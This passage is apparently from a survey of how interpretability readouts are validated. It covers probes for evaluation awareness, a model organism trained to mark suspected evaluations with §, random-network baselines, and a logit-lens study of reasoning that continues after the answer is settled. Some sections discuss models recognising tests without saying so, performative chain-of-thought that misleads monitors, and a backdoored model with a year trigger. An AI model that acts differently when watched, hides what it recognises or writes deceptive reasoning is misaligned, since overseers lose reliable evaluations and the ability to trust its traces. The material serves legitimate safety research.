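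Noël varied the announcement instead of the format, pairing six ways of announcing a test with six ways of announcing ordinary use and wrapping each of the 36 pairs around identical task text. If the resulting direction captured a model's sense of being tested, the wording should matter little. Two directions built from the same wording and different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, but directions built from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording. Four models is a small sample, but two other model families also showed correlations of both signs.

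This undermines the use of one pair of announcements to compare models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used such a method to argue that awareness grows with model size. The only correction Noël could apply to its 15 models was for choosing the best layer, and the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël also rebuilt a different published set of probes with the same method, but scrambled which member of each training pair was labeled as the test. The resulting directions carried no information about testing but still reached 70 to 116% of the published scores.

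Other results favour a real internal signal. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to classify Devbunova's prompts, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Rewriting prompts from the standard dataset could also push a model's answers below chance, while probes trained on the original wording stayed at 0.98 or higher. They infer that a representation survives even when the model answers wrongly. However, the probes were trained on a dataset whose classes can nearly be told apart by individual words, and a rewrite that makes the model answer wrongly may still leave traces of those words.

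What models write is not a reliable standard for checking a probe either. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that probe scores hardly correlated with how strongly six models voiced awareness of being evaluated. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 and was mostly no better than for random directions. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness, so there was little variation to predict. The probe may have measured something else, or the models may have recognised tests without mentioning them.

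### A model trained to reveal what it recognises

To get an answer for each prompt, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to signal its recognition. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. This one began as Qwen3.5-27B, and its training had two stages:

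1. It learned from 164,470 invented documents about a fictional series of models, the X100, that add the sign § to their answers whenever they believe that somebody is evaluating them.
2. It practised on benchmark questions and real chat requests, with edited reasoning that left out any discussion of tests or the sign. Training rewarded the sign on the benchmark questions and its absence on the chat requests.

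The sign § then serves as the label. Donnelly and colleagues built ten probes on the original model, so none could learn what the sign meant, and applied them to the organism before it wrote the sign. Four probes came from contrasting announcements and six from sentences in which the original model had voiced awareness. The table shows the results just before the organism starts reasoning, where the study found its strongest probe.

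| Test prompts | Best of the ten probes | Probe from 16 pairs of announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Real chat requests | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH, a reasoning benchmark | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench, harmful requests with added test cues | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers, agent tasks with hints of testing | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The best median, 0.661, is within the range that irrelevant directions can produce, since twelve neutral directions with the layer chosen the same way had a 95th percentile of 0.692. The high scores on BBH are also suspect. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so a probe could score well by distinguishing the two prompt templates. The Jacobian lens did slightly better, with a median of 0.717 for the best of 22 ways of scoring its output, but it was also near chance on Triggers.

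The directions had an influence even though they predicted poorly. Adding the direction from the 16 pairs to the hidden state raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 40.8%. Subtracting it lowered the rate on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, from 99.9% to 79.1%. Heidari and colleagues had also found that steering along a probe's direction made models voice more awareness, although the probe's score did not predict when they would. An edit can push a hidden state further along a direction than ordinary prompts do, so its effect does not show that the direction accounts for the differences between prompts.

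### Whether the organism is a fair standard

The probes' failure counts against them only if the sign marks the kind of recognition they are supposed to detect. Some evidence suggests that it does. Telling the organism that it was not under evaluation reduced the sign to below 1% on every dataset, even on benchmarks where it otherwise appeared almost every time. Telling it that it was under evaluation raised the rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 94.3%. If the sign depended only on format, a sentence about the situation would not change its rate in this way.

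Without such a sentence, the sign depends heavily on the type of question. Donnelly and colleagues compared it with the original model's output on the same prompts. The organism produced the sign 72.4% of the time when that output had described the question as looking like a test item, and 16.5% of the time otherwise. When the output had expressed suspicion that the user meant to evaluate the model, the rate was only 10.6%, against 23.7% otherwise. Suspicion about the user is the more worrying kind of awareness for safety testing, and the sign largely misses it.

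The training probably explains this. Its second stage paired the sign with benchmark questions and the sign's absence with chat requests, so it confounded format with purpose in the same way Devbunova found in the probes' training data. Klein's results suggest that the organism would learn this confound. On agent tasks, whose format differs from anything in this training, the sign's rate stayed at or below 6.3% even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

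*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives some reason to doubt another possible objection, that training altered the hidden states too much for the original model's probes to fit. Its probes for harmful requests kept similar accuracy on successors of four base models, although further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. However, that study concerned another concept and more conventional training. Its probes also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

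Wang and colleagues propose judging a model organism by whether it reliably shows the intended behaviour and remains about as capable as the model it came from. This one does reasonably well on capability, scoring 88.4% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 91.5% for the original model. Its answers, including the reasoning, became much shorter, often by a factor of two to five.

Model organisms can also be too easy to interpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 of them and found that comparing hidden states before and after training revealed the purpose of the training, even on unrelated text. A method that exploits these traces would score higher on an organism than on a model whose awareness arose naturally. The ten probes did not compare hidden states this way, so this does not explain their results, but it would affect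 attempts to improve on them by training on the organism itself.

The organism is therefore a reasonable standard for whether a model recognises exam-like questions, and the probes did poorly even by that standard. But no result on it could validate a probe for whether a model suspects that someone is testing its conduct. Researchers could examine how much the sign depends on format by giving the organism Devbunova's rewritten chat requests. If it marked nearly all of them, it might have mistaken them for tests or merely learned to attach § to multiple-choice questions. Adding a sentence saying that a real customer needs the answer would help to separate these explanations, because the organism should be less likely to mistake a request for a test when it has more information about its situation.

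## Convincing explanations of untrained networks

Editing a prompt shows which properties of the text a readout responds to. Another control leaves the text alone and changes the network. A researcher replaces the trained weights with random numbers, keeps the architecture, and applies the same method again. If the explanation looks just as good, its quality cannot be evidence about what training taught the model. (The control tasks described earlier randomise labels instead of weights.)

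### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, a standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotional situations. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise, about 500 will pass a test at the 5% level.

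*Dead Salmons* argues that interpretability methods produce similar artefacts, and demonstrates one on a BERT model with random weights. It ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged each sentence's hidden states. At several layers, some components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. But if the random network passes on information about which words the review contains, the probe would still succeed after the correction, and using more reviews would only make that result more certain. *Dead Salmons* describes the harder cases as those where an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a random network.

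### Saliency maps that ignore the weights

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change with a slight change to each individual pixel. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient calculation by setting negative values to zero as it works back through the network.

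Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested such methods on Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 steps, from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. Their measures included the rank correlation between pixels and two measures of visual similarity. As a baseline for unrelated maps, they also compared real maps with random noise on 50 images, and the average similarity was always within 0.005 of zero.

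Gradient maps changed when the weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation maps did not, even after every weight was random. For a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the maps from the trained and random versions were "virtually indistinguishable", so a doctor could not use them to check what the network had learned about bones.

The results were mixed for methods that multiply the gradient by the input. A bird's outline remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the maps still correlated with the originals if the researchers ignored the sign of each pixel's value. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. An invented image with four pixels shows how this can happen:

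| Pixel | Brightness | Trained gradient | Trained map | Random gradient | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Digit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.4 | −0.36 |
| Digit | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.16 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

Both maps leave the background blank and highlight the digit, because a pixel's brightness largely determines how strongly it is highlighted. The maps differ in which of the digit's pixels count for the prediction and which count against it.

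Maps from trained and random networks may agree because both copy the input, but comparing them only with each other does not show whether this is the reason. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining models of the Earth system, therefore also compares each kind of map with the input, and the maps of random networks with one another.

The choice of images also affects whether a method passes the sanity check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one, so it passed. In a photograph of a single bird, a method that traces edges will highlight the bird whether or not the method depends on the weights. Failure on such photographs shows that the method is uninformative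 there, but it may still depend on the weights on other images.

### Features found in random transformers

A sparse autoencoder tries to split a hidden state into a few features chosen from a large learned set. It computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and training makes $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ gives its strength.

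Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of the trained one
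- the same, but with the trained token vectors and unembedding left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh noise instead of a token's usual vector each time the token occurred

For each feature, a language model read passages that activated it and wrote a description. A language model then used the description to judge whether marked words in other passages activated the feature. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder by AUROC. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The randomised versions also resembled the trained model more than the control on standard measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs hidden states. In smaller models, the trained version's description scores were more clearly higher.

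Similar scores concealed different features. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation is spread over the vocabulary by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose towards the later layers. In randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, because most features responded to only one or a few tokens. Some trained features combined high entropy with an accurate description, a combination that did not appear in the randomised models.

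One feature of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. A feature of a random version of the model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described the second feature as responding to nouns for people or bodies with authority over something. This sounded plausible but missed the obvious pattern.

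Heap and colleagues show that a high average score is not enough to establish that an autoencoder's features reflect learned computation. They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and they cite earlier studies that found differences between trained and random networks. Description scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and autoencoders extracted much more from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

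### Alignment maps that learn the task

Interventions are supposed to avoid the weaknesses of probes and descriptions, but they can also succeed on random networks. Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm by changing its hidden states and checking whether its output changes as the algorithm predicts. Take the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm could store whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answer with the other name. The test has four steps:

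1. Run the network on this sentence and on another in which the first person named is the giver, and store both hidden states.
2. Apply an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that rewrites a hidden state in new coordinates. One block of these coordinates stands for the algorithm's variable.
3. Copy that block from the second sentence into the first, undo the map with $\phi^{-1}$, and run the rest of the network.
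4. Check whether the answer is now "Kristi", as the algorithm predicts.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Researchers train $\phi$ to maximize this accuracy, and have usually restricted $\phi$ to linear maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed this restriction. With an eight-layer neural network as the map, they reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Of the trained models, only the two largest had learned the task. The largest began to learn it around training step 3,000, but the eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. In a much smaller network that compared pairs of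 inputs, flexible maps exceeded 80% accuracy before the network was trained.

The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network. One assumption is that the network solves the task, so the theorem does not cover the random networks, and the evidence about them is experimental. A likely explanation is that the map learns the task itself. A random network's hidden state still contains the names and their order, and some hidden state will produce each possible answer, so a flexible map trained on the correct answers can learn which state to produce. Sutter and colleagues found that the map had low accuracy on names absent from its training data, which supports this explanation.

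This revives the earlier dispute over how powerful a probe should be. Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test harder to pass, but it assumes that the network represents the variable linearly. The restriction also doesn't fully solve the problem, because linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did. Swaps with the Jacobian lens are less prone to this problem because nobody trained the lens's word vectors to produce the desired answers.

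### What a random network keeps

Random networks give such good results partly because they do not erase their input. *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) trained probes on sentence vectors from recurrent networks. All the networks received word vectors that other researchers had trained on large collections of text. The table compares an untrained network with the same architecture trained to translate English into French.

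| Property | Most common answer | Average of the word vectors | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0% | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Whether one word has been replaced | 50.0% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9% | 37.1% | 46.2% | 51.7% |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0% | 68.1% | 71.8% | 81.9% |

Tense was already available in the word vectors, so neither the network nor its training added much. Averaging the word vectors hardly revealed the replaced word, but an untrained network did, which is more surprising. Conneau and colleagues attribute the untrained network's result to its architecture. An untrained convolutional network reached only 61.4% on the same task, so a random baseline must use the same architecture as the network under study. *No Training Required* (2019) also found random sentence encoders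 very competitive with trained ones on these probing tasks.

A short calculation shows why autoencoders can also succeed. Suppose a network's input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ has only a few non-zero entries and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. Real layers also contain non-linear functions. In small artificial experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can preserve this sparse structure or even add to it, but did not determine which effect matters more in transformers. Their control shows that the input matters, since the description scores fell to about chance once a token no longer had a consistent vector.

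A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Adebayo and colleagues showed that in a one-layer network, the gradient is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge. Even random weights can therefore produce a map that resembles the output of an edge detector.

A readout that works on an untrained network may still be correct. If a probe can decode tense from the network's states, those states do contain information about tense, but it would be a mistake to attribute that information to training.

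### Choosing what to randomise

Recent studies disagree more about which baseline to use than about whether to use one. *Dead Salmons* recommends choosing among several, because each helps answer a different question.

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and texts | Does training add anything? |
| All weights except the token vectors and unembedding | Also what training taught these two parts | Do the trained layers add anything? |
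| One block of layers | The rest of the network | Does the result depend on that block? |
| The labels used to fit the readout | The trained network and the fitting procedure | Can the fitting procedure produce the result by itself? |
| The readout's directions | The trained network | Does it matter which directions the readout learned? |

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses the last two for its interventions and gives its random directions the same overall statistics as the hidden states.

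Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained Gemma-2-2B but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. The restricted autoencoder that scored closest to an unrestricted one had to keep each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the unrestricted one, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

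These directions were not really random, though, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a learned component of length 0.6. That is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Keeping the directions completely fixed lowered the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in another type of autoencoder, the reconstructed share of variation fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Learning the directions therefore mattered, although a good result on the usual scores is weaker evidence about them than it appears.

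"Random weights" can mean several things. Heap and colleagues found that models with weights redrawn to match the trained weights' mean and variance resembled the trained model more than the model before training did. A study that uses only the initial weights may therefore attribute to training differences that come from the scale of the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports that results depend on the method of randomisation.

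One random network is also a small sample. *Dead Salmons* proposes a test that compares the trained network with $B$ random ones, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. With 20 random networks, this is $1/21$, or just under 0.05. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, instead treats random networks as "a matched reference, not a permutation null". It uses them to measure how much training adds beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout.

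That amount can vary greatly between tasks. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which tests models of the brain's electrical activity, the trained version of one model distinguished two kinds of dementia with an AUROC of 0.767, against 0.574 with random weights. On another diagnostic task, a different model scored 0.836 when trained and 0.835 with random weights. Reporting only the trained scores would have made the second result look more impressive.

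### What a lead over random weights leaves open

Some readouts clearly do better on trained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for concepts in the individual coordinates of hidden states. Its procedure found none of 175 concepts in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in a random Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between token vectors that survive random layers. The test used a single random seed, so the Mistral count might change with another.

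Such a result shows that the architecture and input cannot fully explain a reading, but it does not show that the reading measures what it is said to measure. A picture made by printing a network's weights as pixels would change completely if the weights were randomised, but it would not explain any of the network's decisions. Klein's occupation probes could easily beat the same probes on a random network and still respond to gender.

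Beating a random network is also a low bar, according to *Dead Salmons*, because several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well. For instance, a model might have two separate pathways that can each produce the right answer. A researcher who finds either one could show that it has no counterpart in a random network and present it as the explanation. Disabling that pathway might leave the answer unchanged because the other one takes over, and the researcher would have to intervene on both to show that each was enough.

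## How a study can validate its readout: one example and the proposed standards

Beating a random network rules out one explanation for a reading, and control tasks, text edits and interventions rule out others. Few studies run all of these tests, so researchers have to argue that the ones they chose are enough. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the logit lens to estimate when a language model settles on an answer. They make their argument for the lens in an appendix, where they list five checks of it.

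### When a model settles on its answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who monitor models for safety read it to see how a model reached its decision. If a model had settled on its answer after the second of ten steps, monitors would learn little about that decision from the other eight.

Li and colleagues split each written solution into steps. At the end of each step, they use the lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token, and they count the model as committed if it exceeds 0.3. They also check whether the correct answer has appeared in the text so far. Their main score is the share of steps at which lens and text agree. In this invented example, it is 2 out of 5, or 40%:

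| Step | Lens probability | Committed, by the lens | Answer in the text | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | no | no | yes |
| 2 | 62% | yes | no | no |
| 3 | 80% | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 81% | yes | no | no |
| 5 | 95% | yes | yes | yes |

The average across nine open models and seven reasoning benchmarks was 61.9%. The researchers call a mismatched step "confabulated" if the probability changes by less than 0.02, as at step 4. Such steps made up 58.0% of the mismatches they detected. They conclude that models often settle on an answer and then keep writing text that only looks like deliberation.

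The score has problems that checking the lens cannot fix. It tracks the correct answer rather than the one the model eventually gives. A model that immediately decides on a wrong answer and never mentions the right one would score 100%, because neither the lens nor the text ever shows the correct answer. The definition also doesn't specify which layer the probability comes from, even though the probability often rises sharply near the end of the network.

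The label "confabulated" does not require a high probability, so it also covers steps where the text has already stated the answer but the lens reading stays near zero. At a step of the intended kind, the reading is high, as it was at the previous step, and the text has not yet stated the answer. The answer should therefore normally register in the lens at least two steps before it appears in the text. Yet an estimated 85.4% of the confabulated steps came from solutions without such a lead. Li and colleagues take this to mean that confabulation is more than a by-product of early commitment, but it may instead mean that many of these steps do not follow a commitment at all.

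### The five checks

| Check | Reported result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At the last layer, the lens gives the model's output token | Over 99% of cases | Fidelity |
| Agreement is higher when the model answers correctly | p = 0.001 and p = 0.037 in two models | A relation with another variable, with no stated reason to expect it |
| Agreement is high on a logic benchmark with clear steps | 0.914 for Llama 3.1 8B | Plausibility in one model |
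| Agreement varies widely | From 0.044 to 0.916 | The score is not stuck at one end of its range |
| The lens agrees with another readout, Patchscopes | 75.6% of steps at middle layers, 74.7% at the last | Convergent |

The first check compares only the top token, but the study relies on probabilities. An error such as normalising twice can change these without changing the top token. Comparing probabilities might also have explained why all 5,880 mismatches in Gemma 3 27B were classified as confabulated. Li and colleagues attribute this to a function in the model that compresses large scores, but the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did not show the problem. If the lens and the model gave different probabilities at the last layer, the error would be in the program.

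The theory does not predict the second result. If a model's answer is often fixed before the model writes it, this might happen most on the questions it gets right. Both halves of the score also refer to the correct answer, so the score's definition may create some link with correctness.

The researchers call the third check "natural calibration", but they did not test calibration in the usual sense, which is that events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. Two other models scored only 0.495 and 0.496 on the same logic benchmark. If 0.914 is evidence that the lens works there, these scores should be evidence that it does not.

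The wide spread of scores, which they call "discriminative validity", is not discriminant evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense, because a measure of the wrong property could also produce a wide spread. Some of the spread looks unrelated to reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, four models scored between 0.895 and 0.916 and the other five between 0.128 and 0.254. Qwen2.5 scored 0.895 with 7 billion parameters, 0.193 with 14 billion and 0.897 with 32 billion. Such jumps within one family might come from the answer format or from how the program searches for answers in the text. Discriminant evidence would show that the lens does not respond merely to a word's presence in the problem. The researchers could have tested this by reading the probability of a wrong option that the text mentions as often as the correct one, much as Ruscio and Thompson used decoys.

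After the five checks, Li and colleagues report that a tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four combinations of model and benchmark. This agreement adds little evidence, because the two lenses are closely related. They trained their tuned lens on only 30 examples, so it may not have moved far from its usual starting point, the logit lens.

### What Patchscopes adds

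Patchscopes, which other researchers introduced in 2024, uses the language model itself to translate a hidden state into words. Barez and colleagues give the example of a prompt that repeats items, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". A researcher replaces the hidden state at the question mark with the one under study, and the model should continue the pattern by naming whatever the inserted state represents. The method can reveal information that no single matrix multiplication would extract, so agreement between Patchscopes and the logit lens is more informative than agreement between the tuned lens and the logit lens.

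At middle layers, the two methods disagreed on 24.4% of steps, and in every disagreement only Patchscopes found the correct answer. Li and colleagues infer that the logit lens is conservative, meaning that it misses some commitments but hardly ever detects one that isn't there. However, they do not report how often both methods found the answer and how often neither did. The two hypothetical cases below both match the published figures. Cohen's kappa is 0 when the methods agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

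| | Both find the answer | Neither does | Only Patchscopes does | Lens's share of Patchscopes' finds | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 50.0% | 25.6% | 24.4% | 67% | 0.51 |
| Second case | 0.6% | 75.0% | 24.4% | 2% | 0.04 |

In the second case, the lens results never conflict with the Patchscopes results because the lens rarely detects anything. This could well happen at middle layers if the answer's probability rises mostly near the end of the network.

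Patchscopes may also be the method at fault. Barez and colleagues warn that the inserted state can push the model into conditions it never met in training. The layers after the insertion also keep computing, so if the state contains facts that imply the answer, those layers might compute the answer themselves, much as the tuned lens returned "Paris" from "France". Barez and colleagues describe a related problem in models fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states, which may reconstruct the original text and infer the answer from it. Running Patchscopes on hidden states from unrelated questions would at least show how often it gives the right answer by guessing.

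Even if Patchscopes is always right, the published agreement scores are not lower bounds, contrary to what Li and colleagues say. Suppose the lens misses a commitment on 24.4% of all steps. Correcting those misses would lower an agreement of 61.9% to 37.5% if the text has not yet stated the answer at those steps, and raise it to 86.3% if it has.

### Interventions and forced answers

The researchers also edited hidden states. Let $d$ be the row of the unembedding for the answer's token, scaled to length 1. They replaced the hidden state $h$ with

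$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot d)\,d,$$

trying values of 1, 3, 5 and 10 for $\alpha$, and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. Only $\alpha = 1$ removes the component along $d$. If that component is 4, setting $\alpha$ to 10 turns it into −36, which is a strong push against the word. The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter model on a planning benchmark, where 11 of 20 answers switched between right and wrong. At $\alpha = 10$, one output collapsed into endless repetitions of "ump", a fragment of the answer.

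Li and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, so some of the effect may be general damage. Pushing against a word also makes the model less likely to write it, whether or not that word was already determined earlier. The experiment therefore supports a causal link between this direction and the output, but not the lens's estimate of when the output was determined.

Their experiments on the written reasoning are more relevant. In 2,088 solutions, they cut the text at the confabulated step with the highest lens reading and immediately asked the model for an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. This is criterion evidence that the reading is related to whether the model can already answer. The gain over nearby steps disappeared on the benchmarks for mathematics (−0.3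 points) and graduate-level science (−0.6).

In another test, they replaced the text of one step with text from a different solution. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 points at confabulated steps and by about 2 points elsewhere. Since replacing even a random step barely changed accuracy, the test separates the two kinds of step only weakly. They also found that the committed answer never changed during confabulated steps in 314 solutions, but this follows almost entirely from the definition, because a step counts as confabulated only if the probability hardly moves.

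The most relevant test of commitment would force the model to answer after every reasoning step. The model has plausibly settled on an answer at the step where its forced answers start to match its final answer consistently. Researchers could check whether the lens crosses its threshold for that answer at about the same step, including when the answer is wrong. A model may be able to give an answer without having ruled out the others, so researchers could also insert a step that argues for a different answer. If the lens detects commitment, the model should switch to that answer less often when the step is inserted after the crossing than before it.

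### Standards proposed in 2026

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers who make causal claims to disclose their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the conclusion follows from the data. For example, a large effect from patching a component does not establish that the component normally causes the behaviour, because the edit may have activated a pathway that is usually dormant. Their protocol has five requirements:

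1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a section of their own.
4. For each core assumption, test it, analyse what happens if it fails, or name a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

The fourth requirement would have helped the study of reasoning. Three language models judged the written solutions, and a majority of them agreed with the lens-based labels in only 24% of cases. Li and colleagues present this low agreement as support for their thesis, since confabulated steps are supposed to look like real reasoning. But high agreement could have counted as support too.

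Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the ten papers they examined. They report the same for another 30, but the coders in that audit saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which can hardly show what sections a paper contains. The argument for disclosure does not depend on these counts.

Bugaud proposes in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* that researchers register a prediction before the test data exist. The same rule, applied to interventions, would stop them from choosing the strongest of four settings afterwards.

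Barez and colleagues recommend that probe studies use control tasks, choose the simplest adequate probe, run a causal test, report results for all layers instead of only the best one, clearly distinguish what a model encodes from what it uses, and repeat the experiment with other seeds and data splits. A probe could meet all six standards and still respond to a nuisance variable. For example, Klein's occupation probes are simple but respond to gender, which control tasks would not reveal. Elsewhere in the survey, Barez and colleagues recommend searching for confounding factors, and this should be added to the list.

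Mechanistic Validity, a website whose pages name no author, is the framework that deals most directly with nuisances. It evaluates claims that part of a model performs a certain computation. The version of 16 May 2026 has about 27 criteria under five headings: whether the concept is coherent, whether the instrument is trustworthy, whether the evidence is causal, whether the result generalises, and whether the description goes further than the evidence. The framework rates a claim by its weakest heading. Its *Case Study* of probing gives a claim the lowest verdict, "Proposed", if the claim rests on probe accuracy without an intervention or a control task. It also warns that a probe for the depth of a syntax tree may respond to sentence length.

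Mechanistic Validity's *measurement theory* page calls for baselines and false-alarm rates. In its hypothetical example, a score of 0.48 is compared with 0.38 for random vectors and 0.33 for an untrained network, so the findings are the differences, 0.10 and 0.15. The Patchscopes comparison lacks this kind of information, so nobody knows how often either method would find an answer that was not there.

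The framework's citations need checking. The same page cites Hewitt and Liang's work on control tasks under the title of Hewitt and Manning's paper on the structural probe, and it lists *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* by Sutter and colleagues under a different title. It also says Sutter and colleagues formally proved that flexible alignment maps succeed on random networks, but their theorem does not cover that claim. The case study credits Hewitt and Liang with decoding concepts from random representations, but their control randomised the labels. These errors do not weaken the argument for baselines, which the experiments support.

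The verdicts are also inconsistent. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* says that no published paper has reached the top verdict, "Validated", but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* gives that verdict, within a limited scope, to two results about toy models.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a platform for catching such mistakes. Researchers would use it to post replications, negative results and criticisms, and to debate guidelines that anyone could challenge. Software would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it and issue a warning when one of them failed. Once Ruscio and Thompson had found their normalisation error, for instance, such a system could have flagged every conclusion that relied on the faulty scores. The proposal was partly a response to two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory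 conclusions about one mechanism; a third study later found both partly right. Lan and colleagues offer example guidelines but leave the detailed rules to the community, and they had not yet recruited users when they wrote the paper.

### When usefulness is enough

Some researchers reply that a tool's use can be justified if it helps on a task with a known answer. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has argued for judging interpretability methods by how much they help on such tasks rather than by how completely they explain a model.

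Barez and colleagues describe a case that suits this approach. Researchers had a model that behaved normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt. They built a probe from a simple contrast between "yes" and "no" as answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probe separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. Because the researchers knew which prompts contained the trigger, they could count misses and false alarms. For a filter on that model, it does not matter whether the probe responds to danger, to an intention or to the trigger itself.

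If someone applied the probe to a new model and reported that the model had no deceptive intent, nobody would know the right answer, so confidence in the report would depend on what the probe measures. The original success is weak evidence of what it measures, because the two groups of hidden states were so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

Lan and colleagues add that usefulness needs a definition. A method that steers a model well on one benchmark may fail in practice if the benchmark leaves out important cases. The blog post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that a learned interface for answering questions about hidden states may be useful without providing any understanding of the model. A useful tool should also beat simpler ones, but the tuned-lens detector for prompt injections failed to do so on the tasks where it worked best.

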